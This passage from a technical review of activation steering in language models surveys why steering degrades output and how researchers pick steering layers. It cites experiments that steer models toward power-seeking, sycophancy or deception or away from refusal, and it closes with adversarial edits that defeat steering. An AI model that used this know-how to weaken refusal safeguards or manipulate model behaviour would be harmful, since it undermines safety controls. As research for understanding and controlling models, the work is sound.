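Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, and on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For difference-of-means vectors, the curves accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in preference and utility. Utility usually peaked near α = 0, but weak steering sometimes raised it slightly, which Xu and colleagues suggest may be because unsteered activations don't lie exactly on the surface. They found similar curves when they scaled small trained weight changes up and down,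 so the pattern isn't limited to adding a vector.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula eight, and as the table shows, the same formula can describe a collapse or a plateau. Xu and colleagues used the curves to infer the distance from the surface and never measured it. When they checked held-out questions, they fitted the curves again instead of predicting them. They also measured utility as the probability of two particular answers, which falls whenever steering moves probability to other tokens. This happens even in the simplified model, which has no such surface. The normalisation step could also explain the plateau at high strength, because it stops the output from changing once the steering vector dominates.

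*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers more direct evidence, because it fits a surface to real activations. The model did simple addition over ordered concepts, such as working out what day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line from one answer towards another produced output probabilities unlike any the model normally gives. Steering along the fitted surface kept them much closer to normal. This supports the idea that leaving the surface damages the output, at least for concepts with a simple order. Nobody has fitted a comparable surface for something like sycophancy, and the account doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the later layers.

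### Attention on the wrong tokens

One candidate for what goes wrong is attention. For each token, an attention head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every available token, and each comparison gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights. Some methods steer the query instead of the residual stream. If r is the steering vector for the query and d the number of entries in it, the score for token j becomes

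q · k_j / √d + α (r · k_j) / √d

where q is the query and k_j the key of token j. Softmax ignores anything added equally to all scores, so steering shifts attention only when r · k_j differs between tokens.

Suppose a prompt contains one important token with an attention score of 3 and twenty unimportant tokens with scores of 0. The important token gets half of the attention. If steering raises each unimportant token's score by 1 and leaves the important token's score unchanged, the important token's share falls to 27%. At twice the steering strength, it falls to 12%.

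Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked for this effect in text from mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. For each attention head, they identified the focus set, the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of the head's attention without steering. This set contained fewer than 30 tokens in contexts averaging about 250. They then steered the queries and measured how much attention the focus set lost. Large losses were common and became more common as steering strength increased. As a result, the model often ignored quantities in maths problems under power-seeking steering. In one case it wrote that the cost of a pizza was missing, although the prompt included it.

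Query steering works by shifting attention, so removing every component of the steering vector that does this also removes most of the steering effect. When Luo and colleagues removed just the directions that account for 20% of the variation in keys, the effect largely disappeared. A fix for the damage therefore has to block only the harmful shifts.

Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) finds the few directions that account for 90% of the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of the remaining tokens, then subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along them. Attention can still shift from one focus token to another, but much less of it shifts to the remaining tokens. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads most at risk and leaves the vectors in the others unchanged.

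On Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect. The judge's average score for power-seeking was 1.83 without steering, 2.55 with ordinary query steering and 2.51 with SKOP. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.2% without steering to 22.5% with ordinary steering, but only to 66.6% with SKOP. The average score on four ability benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 26.6 with ordinary steering and to 55.5 with SKOP. Luo and colleagues chose the strengths only for their effect on the target behaviour, which helps to explain why ordinary steering did so badly. But SKOP also preserved ability better across the whole range of strengths they tried, and it made large losses of attention 3 to 10 times rarer.

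Long prompts are a harder test because the important tokens compete with more tokens. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a text for a planted item. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the item 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. At 1,000 tokens, the rate was above 99% in all three cases. The test covered one model and one formatting instruction.

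A separate ablation gives the best evidence that shifts in attention cause the harm. Within the high-risk heads, the part of the vector that SKOP removes caused most of the loss of ability, while the part it keeps produced most of the steering effect. But this evidence covers only query steering. Most methods add a vector to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and the inputs to the MLPs, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Even within attention, the effect depends on where the vector is added. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a given query equally.

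*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that changes in attention weights contribute little to the intended effect of residual-stream steering. The researchers steered three models towards or away from refusal. At each token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights, then ran it with steering using the stored weights. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they held the value vectors fixed instead. They did not test whether the stored weights also protected the model's other abilities, so changes in attention may still cause some of the damage in residual-stream steering while adding little to the intended effect.

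### Build-up over a conversation

Most users add the vector at every generated token, and each addition also affects later tokens. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and steering at one layer changes the keys and values that later layers store. Each new token is therefore steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that steering has already changed. As a conversation goes on, these altered entries make up a growing share of the context.

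*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tracks the result in Qwen 3 8B over 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method. A judge model rated whether each reply expressed the target concept and whether it was at least fairly fluent. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
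|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Reading vector | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| Principal components of the target examples | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| Contrastive covariance | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which removes from the vector the directions along which other concepts also vary. With CAA, the model fell into loops of repeated text. The unsteered model stayed fluent throughout, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the decline. The paper set each method's strength by its performance on the first turn, and CAA's strength didn't suit a long conversation. Persistent steering with the principal-components vector didn't harm fluency, but the output hardly expressed the concept either.

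The paper attributes the decline to the keys and values stored in the cache, but the text of the model's earlier replies could also cause it, because that text stays in the context and models tend to continue repetitive text. To separate the two causes, one could keep the text of the conversation, recompute the cache without steering, and check whether the next reply recovers. The paper doesn't include this test, so it shows that damage grows over a conversation but not how much of that growth comes from the cache.

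The effect of steering can also grow within a single reply. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far steering moved the next-token probabilities at each position. With CAA at α = 3, the divergence roughly doubled over a reply in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Mistral 7B it grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens. When they removed a small part of the steering vector, the growth in Mistral dropped to 2.5-fold.

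### Directions to which the output is sensitive

The part Azizi and colleagues removed lies along what they call sharp directions. A small change to the steering vector along a sharp direction has a large effect on the model's output, while the same change along a flat direction has hardly any. To find these directions, they picked a token that signals the target behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative logarithm of that token's probability at the start of the reply. They then estimated the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

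If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the curvature term for a step of 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. In the three models tested, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. Azizi and colleagues argue that the high-curvature directions mostly reflect how strongly the later layers amplify a change, and that this amplification varies from prompt to prompt and has little to do with the target behaviour.

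The correction subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions:

v_clean = v − Pv

where P projects a vector onto those directions. The subtracted part typically made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, removing it turns the vector by only about 13 degrees and shortens it by less than 3%.

This small change improved generated text in all 25 combinations of model, task and layer that Azizi and colleagues tried. The improvement was clearest for refusal of harmful requests at α = 5. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of these requests. A CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. For sycophancy, the cleaned vector only reduced the harm that CAA did to honesty. Removing too many directions can also make results worse. On Llama's sycophancy task, removing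 5 directions worked best, and removing 25 did worse.

Azizi and colleagues describe the sharp directions as adversarial, but the evidence fits "disruptive" better. When they steered with the sharp part alone, rescaled, the model preferred the wrong token on 53% to 100% of prompts in every condition. But random vectors did so on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions, so many of these results don't show a special tendency to reverse behaviour. The sharp part doesn't consistently oppose refusal either. On harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, it made Qwen and Llama refuse 95% to 97% of the time.

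In Llama, the sharp part makes up only 2.6% of the CAA vector's squared length, but removing it cut CAA's divergence from the unsteered model to between a third and a quarter of its original value. The paper goes further and claims that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the divergence, because the full vector and the sharp part gave nearly identical curves. That comparison is weaker evidence than the removal result and can't establish the claim, because the sharp part had been rescaled.

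The theory describes small changes around α = 1, but the tests on generated text used strengths of 3 and 5, where the formal guarantees no longer hold. Those tests scored the target behaviour, not fluency. The closest evidence on fluency comes from the refusal test at α = 5, where the sharp part alone produced mostly incoherent text.

### Which explanations compete?

All four mechanisms could operate in the same model. An altered query may be outside its usual range, so misplaced attention may be one form of the off-distribution problem. The cache could carry errors from any source forward to later tokens.

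The two accounts differ on whether the size or the direction of the steering matters more. If damage depended only on how far steering moved an activation, subtracting the sharp part of the vector would hardly help, because the remaining vector is almost as long as the original. The validity formula avoids this problem by letting L depend on direction, but it then has to assume that sharp directions lead away from the surface unusually fast, which nobody has measured. The closest evidence comes from one layer of Qwen, where Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 along which activations vary most in ordinary text. The two groups overlapped no more than random ones would. Sharp directions are therefore not the ones in which activations usually move, which is compatible with the off-distribution account but doesn't establish it.

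The mechanisms also differ in how much of the damage a user could avoid. In query steering, SKOP removed nearly nine-tenths of the average benchmark loss and left the target behaviour almost as strong. This suggests that, at least for query steering, the harm doesn't come only from shifting probability towards the target, because then any method that steered equally well would cause about as much damage.

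## Which layer works best?

In most of the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models that researchers have tested, steering changes behaviour most at layers slightly before the middle of the network, at a fractional depth of about 0.35 to 0.5. But Qwen2.5 7B responds best at around 0.65 to 0.75, and changing a single factual answer may require a layer close to the output. The best layer also depends on how researchers build the steering vector and test the result, so they usually find it by trying many layers.

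### How a layer sweep works

A layer sweep repeats the same steering experiment at one layer after another. The researcher builds a vector from each layer's activations, adds it at that layer alone and measures the target behaviour on questions that played no part in building the vector. A common score compares a push towards the behaviour with a push away from it:

effect at layer ℓ = B(+1, ℓ) − B(−1, ℓ)

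B is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and +1 and −1 are the values of α. If B is 0.70 under positive steering and 0.45 under negative steering, the effect is 0.25.

This score shows how strongly the model's answers respond to a push at that layer. It doesn't show where the model stores the concept, and it depends on the strength, as these invented results for two layers illustrate:

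| Layer | Shift at α = 1 | Shift at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

A sweep at α = 1 alone would pick layer 10, while a sweep at both strengths would pick layer 16.

Raj first tested every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 to find the one with the largest effect. Raj then tried the nine layers centred on that one at eight strengths between −2 and 2, and selected the layer where the best positive gain and the best negative gain had the largest sum. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of strengths, with five values of α from 1 to 10 at each of 22 layers. They chose settings for the multiple-choice tests using 50 questions per behaviour, so a single answer changes accuracy by 0.02, and small differences between neighbouring layers may be due to chance.

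### Early results on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer of Llama 2 7B and 13B, with α = 1 and α = −1. In the 7B model, the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours, and all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

They also added the vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked even better, but their effect fell steeply around layer 17. A longer residual stream would weaken the same vector at later layers, but this probably can't explain such a sudden fall. If Llama 2's stream grew by 4.5% per layer, as GPT-2-XL's does, it would be only 19% longer at layer 17 than at layer 13.

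*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the sweep to the 70B model but tested only refusal. In all three sizes, steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, although its peak effect was smaller in the larger models. The best layers for strengthening and weakening refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model.

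### Sweeps on other models

Raj's results show that a depth of 0.4 doesn't suit every model. The layers selected for the seven behaviours were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28, they were 17 to 19. The selected layer varied much less between behaviours within a model than between models. Layer 13 was selected for six of the seven behaviours in Mistral, and layer 18 for five in Qwen2.5. The widest spread was in Llama 3.1, from layer 12 for myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) to layer 16 for sycophancy.

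*PERSONA* (2026) also found that Qwen2.5 7B responds best to steering at a late layer. It tested ten personality vectors at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, all with α = 1. Layer 20 had the highest average score and was best for eight of the ten vectors. Because the test skipped four layers at a time, the true peak could be anywhere between layers 16 and 24. In the newer Qwen3.5 9B, however, Hundia and colleagues found that the best layers for multiple-choice questions were between 11 and 18.

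There is less evidence on larger recent models. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) included Qwen2.5 32B, but steering at α = 1 hardly affected it. The average probability of the desired answer rose from 82.7% to 83.1% with a randomly chosen layer, and to 83.4% with the best selection method. Such small changes are weak evidence about where to steer. Layer choice mattered more when the paper compared layers in Llama 3 8B for conscientiousness. Steering at layer 15 raised the score, steering at early layers did almost nothing, and steering at some other layers pushed the score below its unsteered value.

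The table also includes two studies with different set-ups. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered five neighbouring layers at once. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to change a model's one-token factual answers, such as from "London" to "Paris". The depths are calculated as if each study numbers layers from 0. If a study numbers them from 1, its depths would be about 0.03 lower in a 32-layer model.

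| Model | Behaviour | Best layers | Fractional depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Seven behaviours | 13 and neighbours | about 0.42 | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | Seven behaviours | usually 14–15 | 0.36–0.38 | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | Refusal | not listed | about 0.4 | Ali and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Seven behaviours | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | Raj |
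| Mistral 7B | Seven behaviours | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seven behaviours | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Seven behaviours | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Personality traits | 20 | 0.74 | *PERSONA* |
| Llama 3 8B | Conscientiousness | 15 | 0.48 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four behaviours | 11–18 | 0.35–0.58 | Hundia and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 20 | 0.65 | Hundia and colleagues |
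| Qwen3.5 9B | Five behaviours | 11–18 | 0.35–0.58 | Hundia and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Deception | 11–15 | 0.35–0.48 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy; treating a situation as high-stakes | 6–10 | 0.19–0.32 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Gemma 2 2B | Factual answer | 22 | 0.88 | Billa |
| OLMo 2 1B | Factual answer | 13 | 0.87 | Billa |

The sycophancy rows for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the set-up matters. Three studies of the model chose layers 6–10, layer 16 and layer 20, using different examples, strengths and tests. Hundia and colleagues also didn't search below layer 10. Azizi and colleagues found that the most effective layer varied with the task too. A published "best layer" is therefore a good place to start a search, but a user who changes the examples or the test should check it again.

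### Why would middle layers work best?

The usual explanation is that early layers haven't yet formed abstract concepts such as refusal, so a vector has little to capture. Late layers have formed them, but too little computation remains for the model to act on a change.

There is good evidence that concepts take shape partway through the network. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 2 7B in two dimensions, the examples of refusing and complying formed separate groups at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Across the behaviours they studied, this separation appeared about a third of the way through the model, shortly before the best steering layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model and a Llama model, where the direction for a personality trait changed at one layer and then stayed stable to the end. Adding the vector to the output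 of a single attention block made the trait much stronger only when the block was at that layer, which was usually layer 20 in the Qwen model and layer 14 in the Llama model.

Adding a steering vector can work at a layer that is a poor place to build one. Vectors built at layer 13 of Llama 2 also worked when added at earlier layers, so those layers can pass on a direction that they can't yet supply. An ordinary sweep builds a new vector at each layer, so weak results at early layers may come from weak vectors rather than from where they were added. The layer 13 test doesn't fully separate these two causes, because the residual stream usually has a smaller norm at earlier layers, which makes the same vector relatively stronger there.

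The claim about late layers is harder to defend if it is only about how many layers are left. In Llama 2 7B, the effect of the layer-13 vectors fell steeply around layer 17, with 14 layers left, but in Qwen2.5 7B most behaviours responded best at layer 18, with only nine left. Panickssery and colleagues suggest instead that by about layer 17 the model may already have used the relevant information, so changing it no longer has much effect. Different models could reach that point at different depths, which would fit Raj's results better.

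Billa's experiments on factual answers are the clearest exception to the middle-layer rule. In one task, Gemma 2 2B had to continue a sequence such as the days of the week. A small trained network could recover the right next item from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, so the information was available early. Billa also used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation to see which token it would predict. Its accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering effectiveness followed the same pattern. Billa measured it by dividing the rise in the target token's probability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that steering caused on unrelated prompts. This ratio was 0.000 at layer 13 and 1.31 at layer 24.

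Billa's explanation is that the output step is approximately linear, so its response to a steered activation is roughly the sum of its responses to the original activation and to the vector:

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

C turns an activation into a score for each token, and steering works if C(v) gives the target token a high score. At late layers, where little processing remains, steering is close to raising the score of "Paris" directly. It makes sense that one token needs no further computation, but the result may not carry over to traits that have to shape a whole reply. In Billa's own test of refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, steering at the middle layer did work.

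The best layer may depend on what the model still has to do with the added information, which would fit most of these results. For example, turning a tendency to refuse into a suitable answer takes more processing than naming a city. None of these studies tests this directly by varying the task while keeping the model, the vector and the relative strength the same.

### Detecting a behaviour and steering it

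Researchers can also use a vector to detect a behaviour, by measuring how far an activation points along the vector and treating a high value as a sign that the behaviour is present. The layer where detection works best may not be the best layer for steering, because information can be present at a layer without later layers using it, as steering requires.

Bajwa and Poesio chose the two kinds of layer separately for three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For detection, they measured how often a difference-of-means detector scored a random example with the behaviour above a random one without it. This rate would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. They chose the earliest layer with the highest rate.

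For steering, they showed the model a dialogue without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and calculated

normalised effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_with and D_without are the averages for unsteered dialogues with and without the behaviour. If these were 0.4 and −0.6, and steering raised the second to −0.1, the effect would be 0.5, or half the gap. Bajwa and Poesio measured this effect one layer at a time and chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total. They steered a block because the effect was spread over several layers.

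| Behaviour | Best detection layer | Detection score | Steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

The match for deception means little, because the detection score was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. For the other two behaviours, the best detection layer was nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that detection peaks later when the distinction is more complex. Recognising sycophancy, for instance, requires distinguishing agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one, which depends on information about both the reply and the facts.

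The steering test may favour early layers. It steers only the tokens of the dialogue, but the model answers at a later token, so the change has to reach the answer through attention in the layers above. The test also measures how the model judges a dialogue, which can differ from how it writes. On dialogues unlike the training examples, the strongest steering towards high-stakes awareness produced a normalised effect of 1.34, more than the whole gap, but a judge model's rating of the steered replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The study didn't compare layers 6–10 with the detection layers on generated text, so it doesn't show that layers 6–10 are the best place to change what the model writes.

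Hundia and colleagues compared separability with steering performance across layers. Separability is the distance between the two sets of examples along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each set. To measure steering performance, they had a judge model score free-text replies from 0 to 1. In Qwen3.5 9B, with vectors built from the last token of each example reply, separability peaked at layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18.

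| Behaviour | No steering | Most separable layer | Best steering layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The gap between the most separable layer and the best layer depends heavily on how the vector is built. When the vector was built from activations averaged over the whole reply instead, the most separable layer scored 0.99 for corrigibility, the same as the best layer, and 0.83 for sycophancy, where the best layer scored 0.89. Separability can therefore help in choosing a steering layer, but high separability doesn't guarantee that steering there will work.

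### Choosing a layer when the text must stay fluent

The best layer can also change if the text must be readable. In the invented example with layers 10 and 16, suppose α = 2 garbles the text at layer 16 but not at layer 10. Layer 16 still has the largest shift overall, 0.32, but the largest shift with readable text is 0.24, at layer 10.

Judge models can hide this problem by giving broken text a high score for the target behaviour. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards corrigibility at layer 25 and asked whether it would accept a change to its writing style. At α = 2 the reply was fluent and scored 5 on a scale from −5 to 5. At α = 10 the model kept repeating the same question, but the reply still scored 3. They therefore considered only settings at which roughly nine in ten replies were at least somewhat fluent. For one set of vectors for myopic reward in Llama 3.1 8B, no strength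 met this requirement at eight of the layers.

Bajwa and Poesio's results for sycophancy show that the range of useful coefficients at a given steering block can be narrow. With difference-of-means vectors, a coefficient of 0.5 left the replies to false arithmetic claims coherent (9.2 out of 10) but hardly more sycophantic. A coefficient of 1 raised sycophancy from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but coherence dropped to 4.2. They chose the block without considering coherence, so a different block might have offered a better trade-off between the two.

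Raj also selects the layer by behavioural shift alone, and then limits the loss of general ability only when choosing α. This procedure can miss a layer that shifts behaviour slightly less but preserves much more general ability.

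## Can a good layer be found without testing every one?

A layer sweep picks one layer for all inputs, although the best layer varies from one input to the next. Newer methods either predict a layer for each input or score the layers without steering the model. In tests on two-choice questions, one of the scoring methods usually picked a layer within two layers of the best, but it could be much further off after small changes to the wording.

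### What a fixed layer costs

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how much steerability is lost by using one fixed layer for all questions about a behaviour. They used two-choice questions on 13 behaviours and steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at each layer in turn, with α running from −1.5 to 1.5. They then compared each question's steerability at its own best layer with its steerability at the layer that had the highest average for the behaviour. Using each question's best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. That layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. The gains in steerability are upper limits, because they depend on knowing the result at every layer before choosing one.

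The paper also proves that the best layer can depend on the input, using a model small enough to check by hand. Each activation has two entries, a and b. Layer 1 holds the token's embedding, and layer 2 replaces any negative entry with zero. An invented behaviour score then equals 2a − 1 plus a term that depends on b. This term falls from 0 to −3 as b goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until b reaches 12, and then rises by 0.75 for each further unit of b.

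Difference of means gives the vector (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The two differ because replacing negative entries with zero changes the averages. With α = 1, the scores for two of the model's four tokens are:

| Embedding | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

For the first token, steering at layer 1 moves b from −32 to −38. Layer 2 turns either value into zero, so only the helpful increase in a remains. Steering at layer 2 raises b to 4, which lowers the score by three points. For the second token, steering at layer 1 lowers b from 16 to 10, where the score is poor, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 20. For both tokens, steering at the wrong layer gives a worse result than not steering at all.

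Gadgil and colleagues picked these numbers to produce the effect. If the score changed in proportion to b, one layer would be best for all four tokens. The example therefore shows that the best layer can vary, but it doesn't explain why it varies in Llama or Qwen.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to capture some of this gain by choosing the layer for each prompt. An existing embedding model from OpenAI turns the prompt into a vector, and the network maps that vector to a layer. They trained the network on 400 questions per behaviour, each labelled with its best layer. Finding those labels takes a full sweep of the layers, so the method improves on a sweep's result but doesn't save the computation.

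The table compares the predicted layers with the best fixed layer on new questions. The Learn to Steer method computes a different steering vector for each input.

| Model | Steering vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | Learn to Steer | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | Learn to Steer | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

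With CAA vectors, the predictor captured roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. On two further tasks, truthfulness and safety, it picked the best layer only 40% to 45% of the time. However, a question's second- or third-best layer also beat the fixed layer on average.

The predictor also worked on prompts that differed from its training data. Gadgil and colleagues added a sentence for or against the behaviour, either to the user's message or to the system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation). With CAA vectors, predicted layers beat the fixed layer by 14% to 47% in Llama and by 12% to 29% in Qwen. The ceilings of 55% and 86% apply to the original prompts, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the possible gain this was. The test was fairly mild, since the behaviours and the style of question stayed the same.

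The largest improvement was in Qwen3 32B, a newer model with 64 layers. Using predicted layers instead of a fixed one raised CAA's steerability from 0.23 to 0.99, and the share of questions that steering moved in the intended direction from 52% to 78%. In the two models where the paper checked fluency, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, GPT-5.5 rated steered and unsteered replies almost equally fluent, but only at α = 1.

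### Scoring layers without steering

Other methods use only the activations that the researcher has already recorded to build the steering vector. LayerNavigator, which Sun, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each layer the score

S = D + C

D measures how well the two sets of examples separate along the steering vector. It equals B / (B + W), where B is the variance between the two averages and W is the variance within the sets. C is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, so it equals 1 if every difference points the same way.

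TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, measures how far the pairs' differences spread out. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each layer, rescale every entry of the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the examples.
2. For each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the one with it, and treat the result as a point.
3. Join all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines (a minimum spanning tree) and add up the lengths of the lines.
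4. Steer at the layer with the largest total.

Suppose three pairs have rescaled differences of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1) at one layer. Two lines of length 1 join these points, so the score is 2. At another layer the differences are (2, 0), (2, 3) and (5, 3). The two lines now have length 3, so the score is 6 and TopoSteer ranks this layer higher. Moving all the points at a layer by the same amount wouldn't change its score, so the average difference doesn't directly affect it.

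LayerNavigator and TopoSteer can rank the same layers in opposite orders. If B and W are both 1, D is 0.5. Doubling the spread of the examples around the same averages raises W to 4 and lowers D to 0.2, but doubles TopoSteer's score if the rescaling in step 1 stays the same.

Rewarding spread is odd, because the steering vector is an average of these differences and represents them less well the more they vary. Nguyen and colleagues prove how the two scores diverge, but this doesn't show that a layer with more spread should steer better, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. They warn that a high score can come from one long line between two separate groups of points, in which case the average may represent neither group. TopoSteer therefore also reports the longest line's share of the total.

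Those experiments covered six behaviours, including conscientiousness and self-improvement. They used about 700 pairs to build each vector and 100 new questions to test it. The table gives the average percentage probability of the target answer when one layer is steered at α = 1. The random layer comes from the middle third of the network.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
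|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The last column shows a variant that rescales every difference to length 1 before joining the points. The paper's claim that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons applies to this variant. The comparisons covered the five models with one, two or three steered layers. The score as defined in the four steps won seven, lost seven and tied one.

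When only one layer is steered, the variant's lead comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5 3B, where it selected the last layer for all six behaviours. No later layer processes a vector added there, and the test scores only a "yes" or "no", so this lead may not hold for longer replies.

The paper mainly compares TopoSteer with other selectors, not with the best layer found by testing every one. The closest it comes to that is a comparison with W2S-Multi, which tests every layer on 200 extra questions per behaviour and then predicts which layers to steer for each prompt. Averaged over one, two and three steered layers, the probability of the target answer was 75.3% without steering, 78.9% with TopoSteer and 81.3% with W2S-Multi. TopoSteer achieved about 60% of W2S-Multi's gain and took 8.4 minutes for all six behaviours, compared with 15.9 for W2S-Multi. On Qwen2.5 3B, however, TopoSteer lowered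 the average from 64.3% to 62.3%, so a user who relied on it without testing would have made the target answer less likely.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) use a simpler rule to select a group of layers. They compute a difference-of-means direction at every layer and keep the one most similar, on average, to the others. Then they measure how far each set's average activation lies along that direction at each layer, and steer only where one value is positive and the other negative. The rule depends on where zero falls, so it would accept a layer with values of 0.2 and −0.1 but reject one with values of 5 and 1, which are much further apart.

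Dang and Ngo report that their method keeps about 100% of the models' general capability. They tested this on five benchmarks cut down to 100 questions each, which is too few to detect a loss of a point or two reliably. The method also rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the layer rule.

### What happens when the wording changes

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested whether LayerNavigator's choice of layer holds up when the text is changed slightly. It used three programs that replace words with synonyms, alter individual characters or substitute words suggested by another language model. Each program searched for edits that made the steered model less likely to give the target answer, with a similarity check meant to preserve the meaning. These edits are closer to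 a deliberate attack than to ordinary typing errors.

In Qwen3 14B, a difference-of-means vector for conscientiousness pushed the answer in the intended direction on 90% of the scored questions. After the test questions were edited, with the vector and layer unchanged, it did so on 41%.

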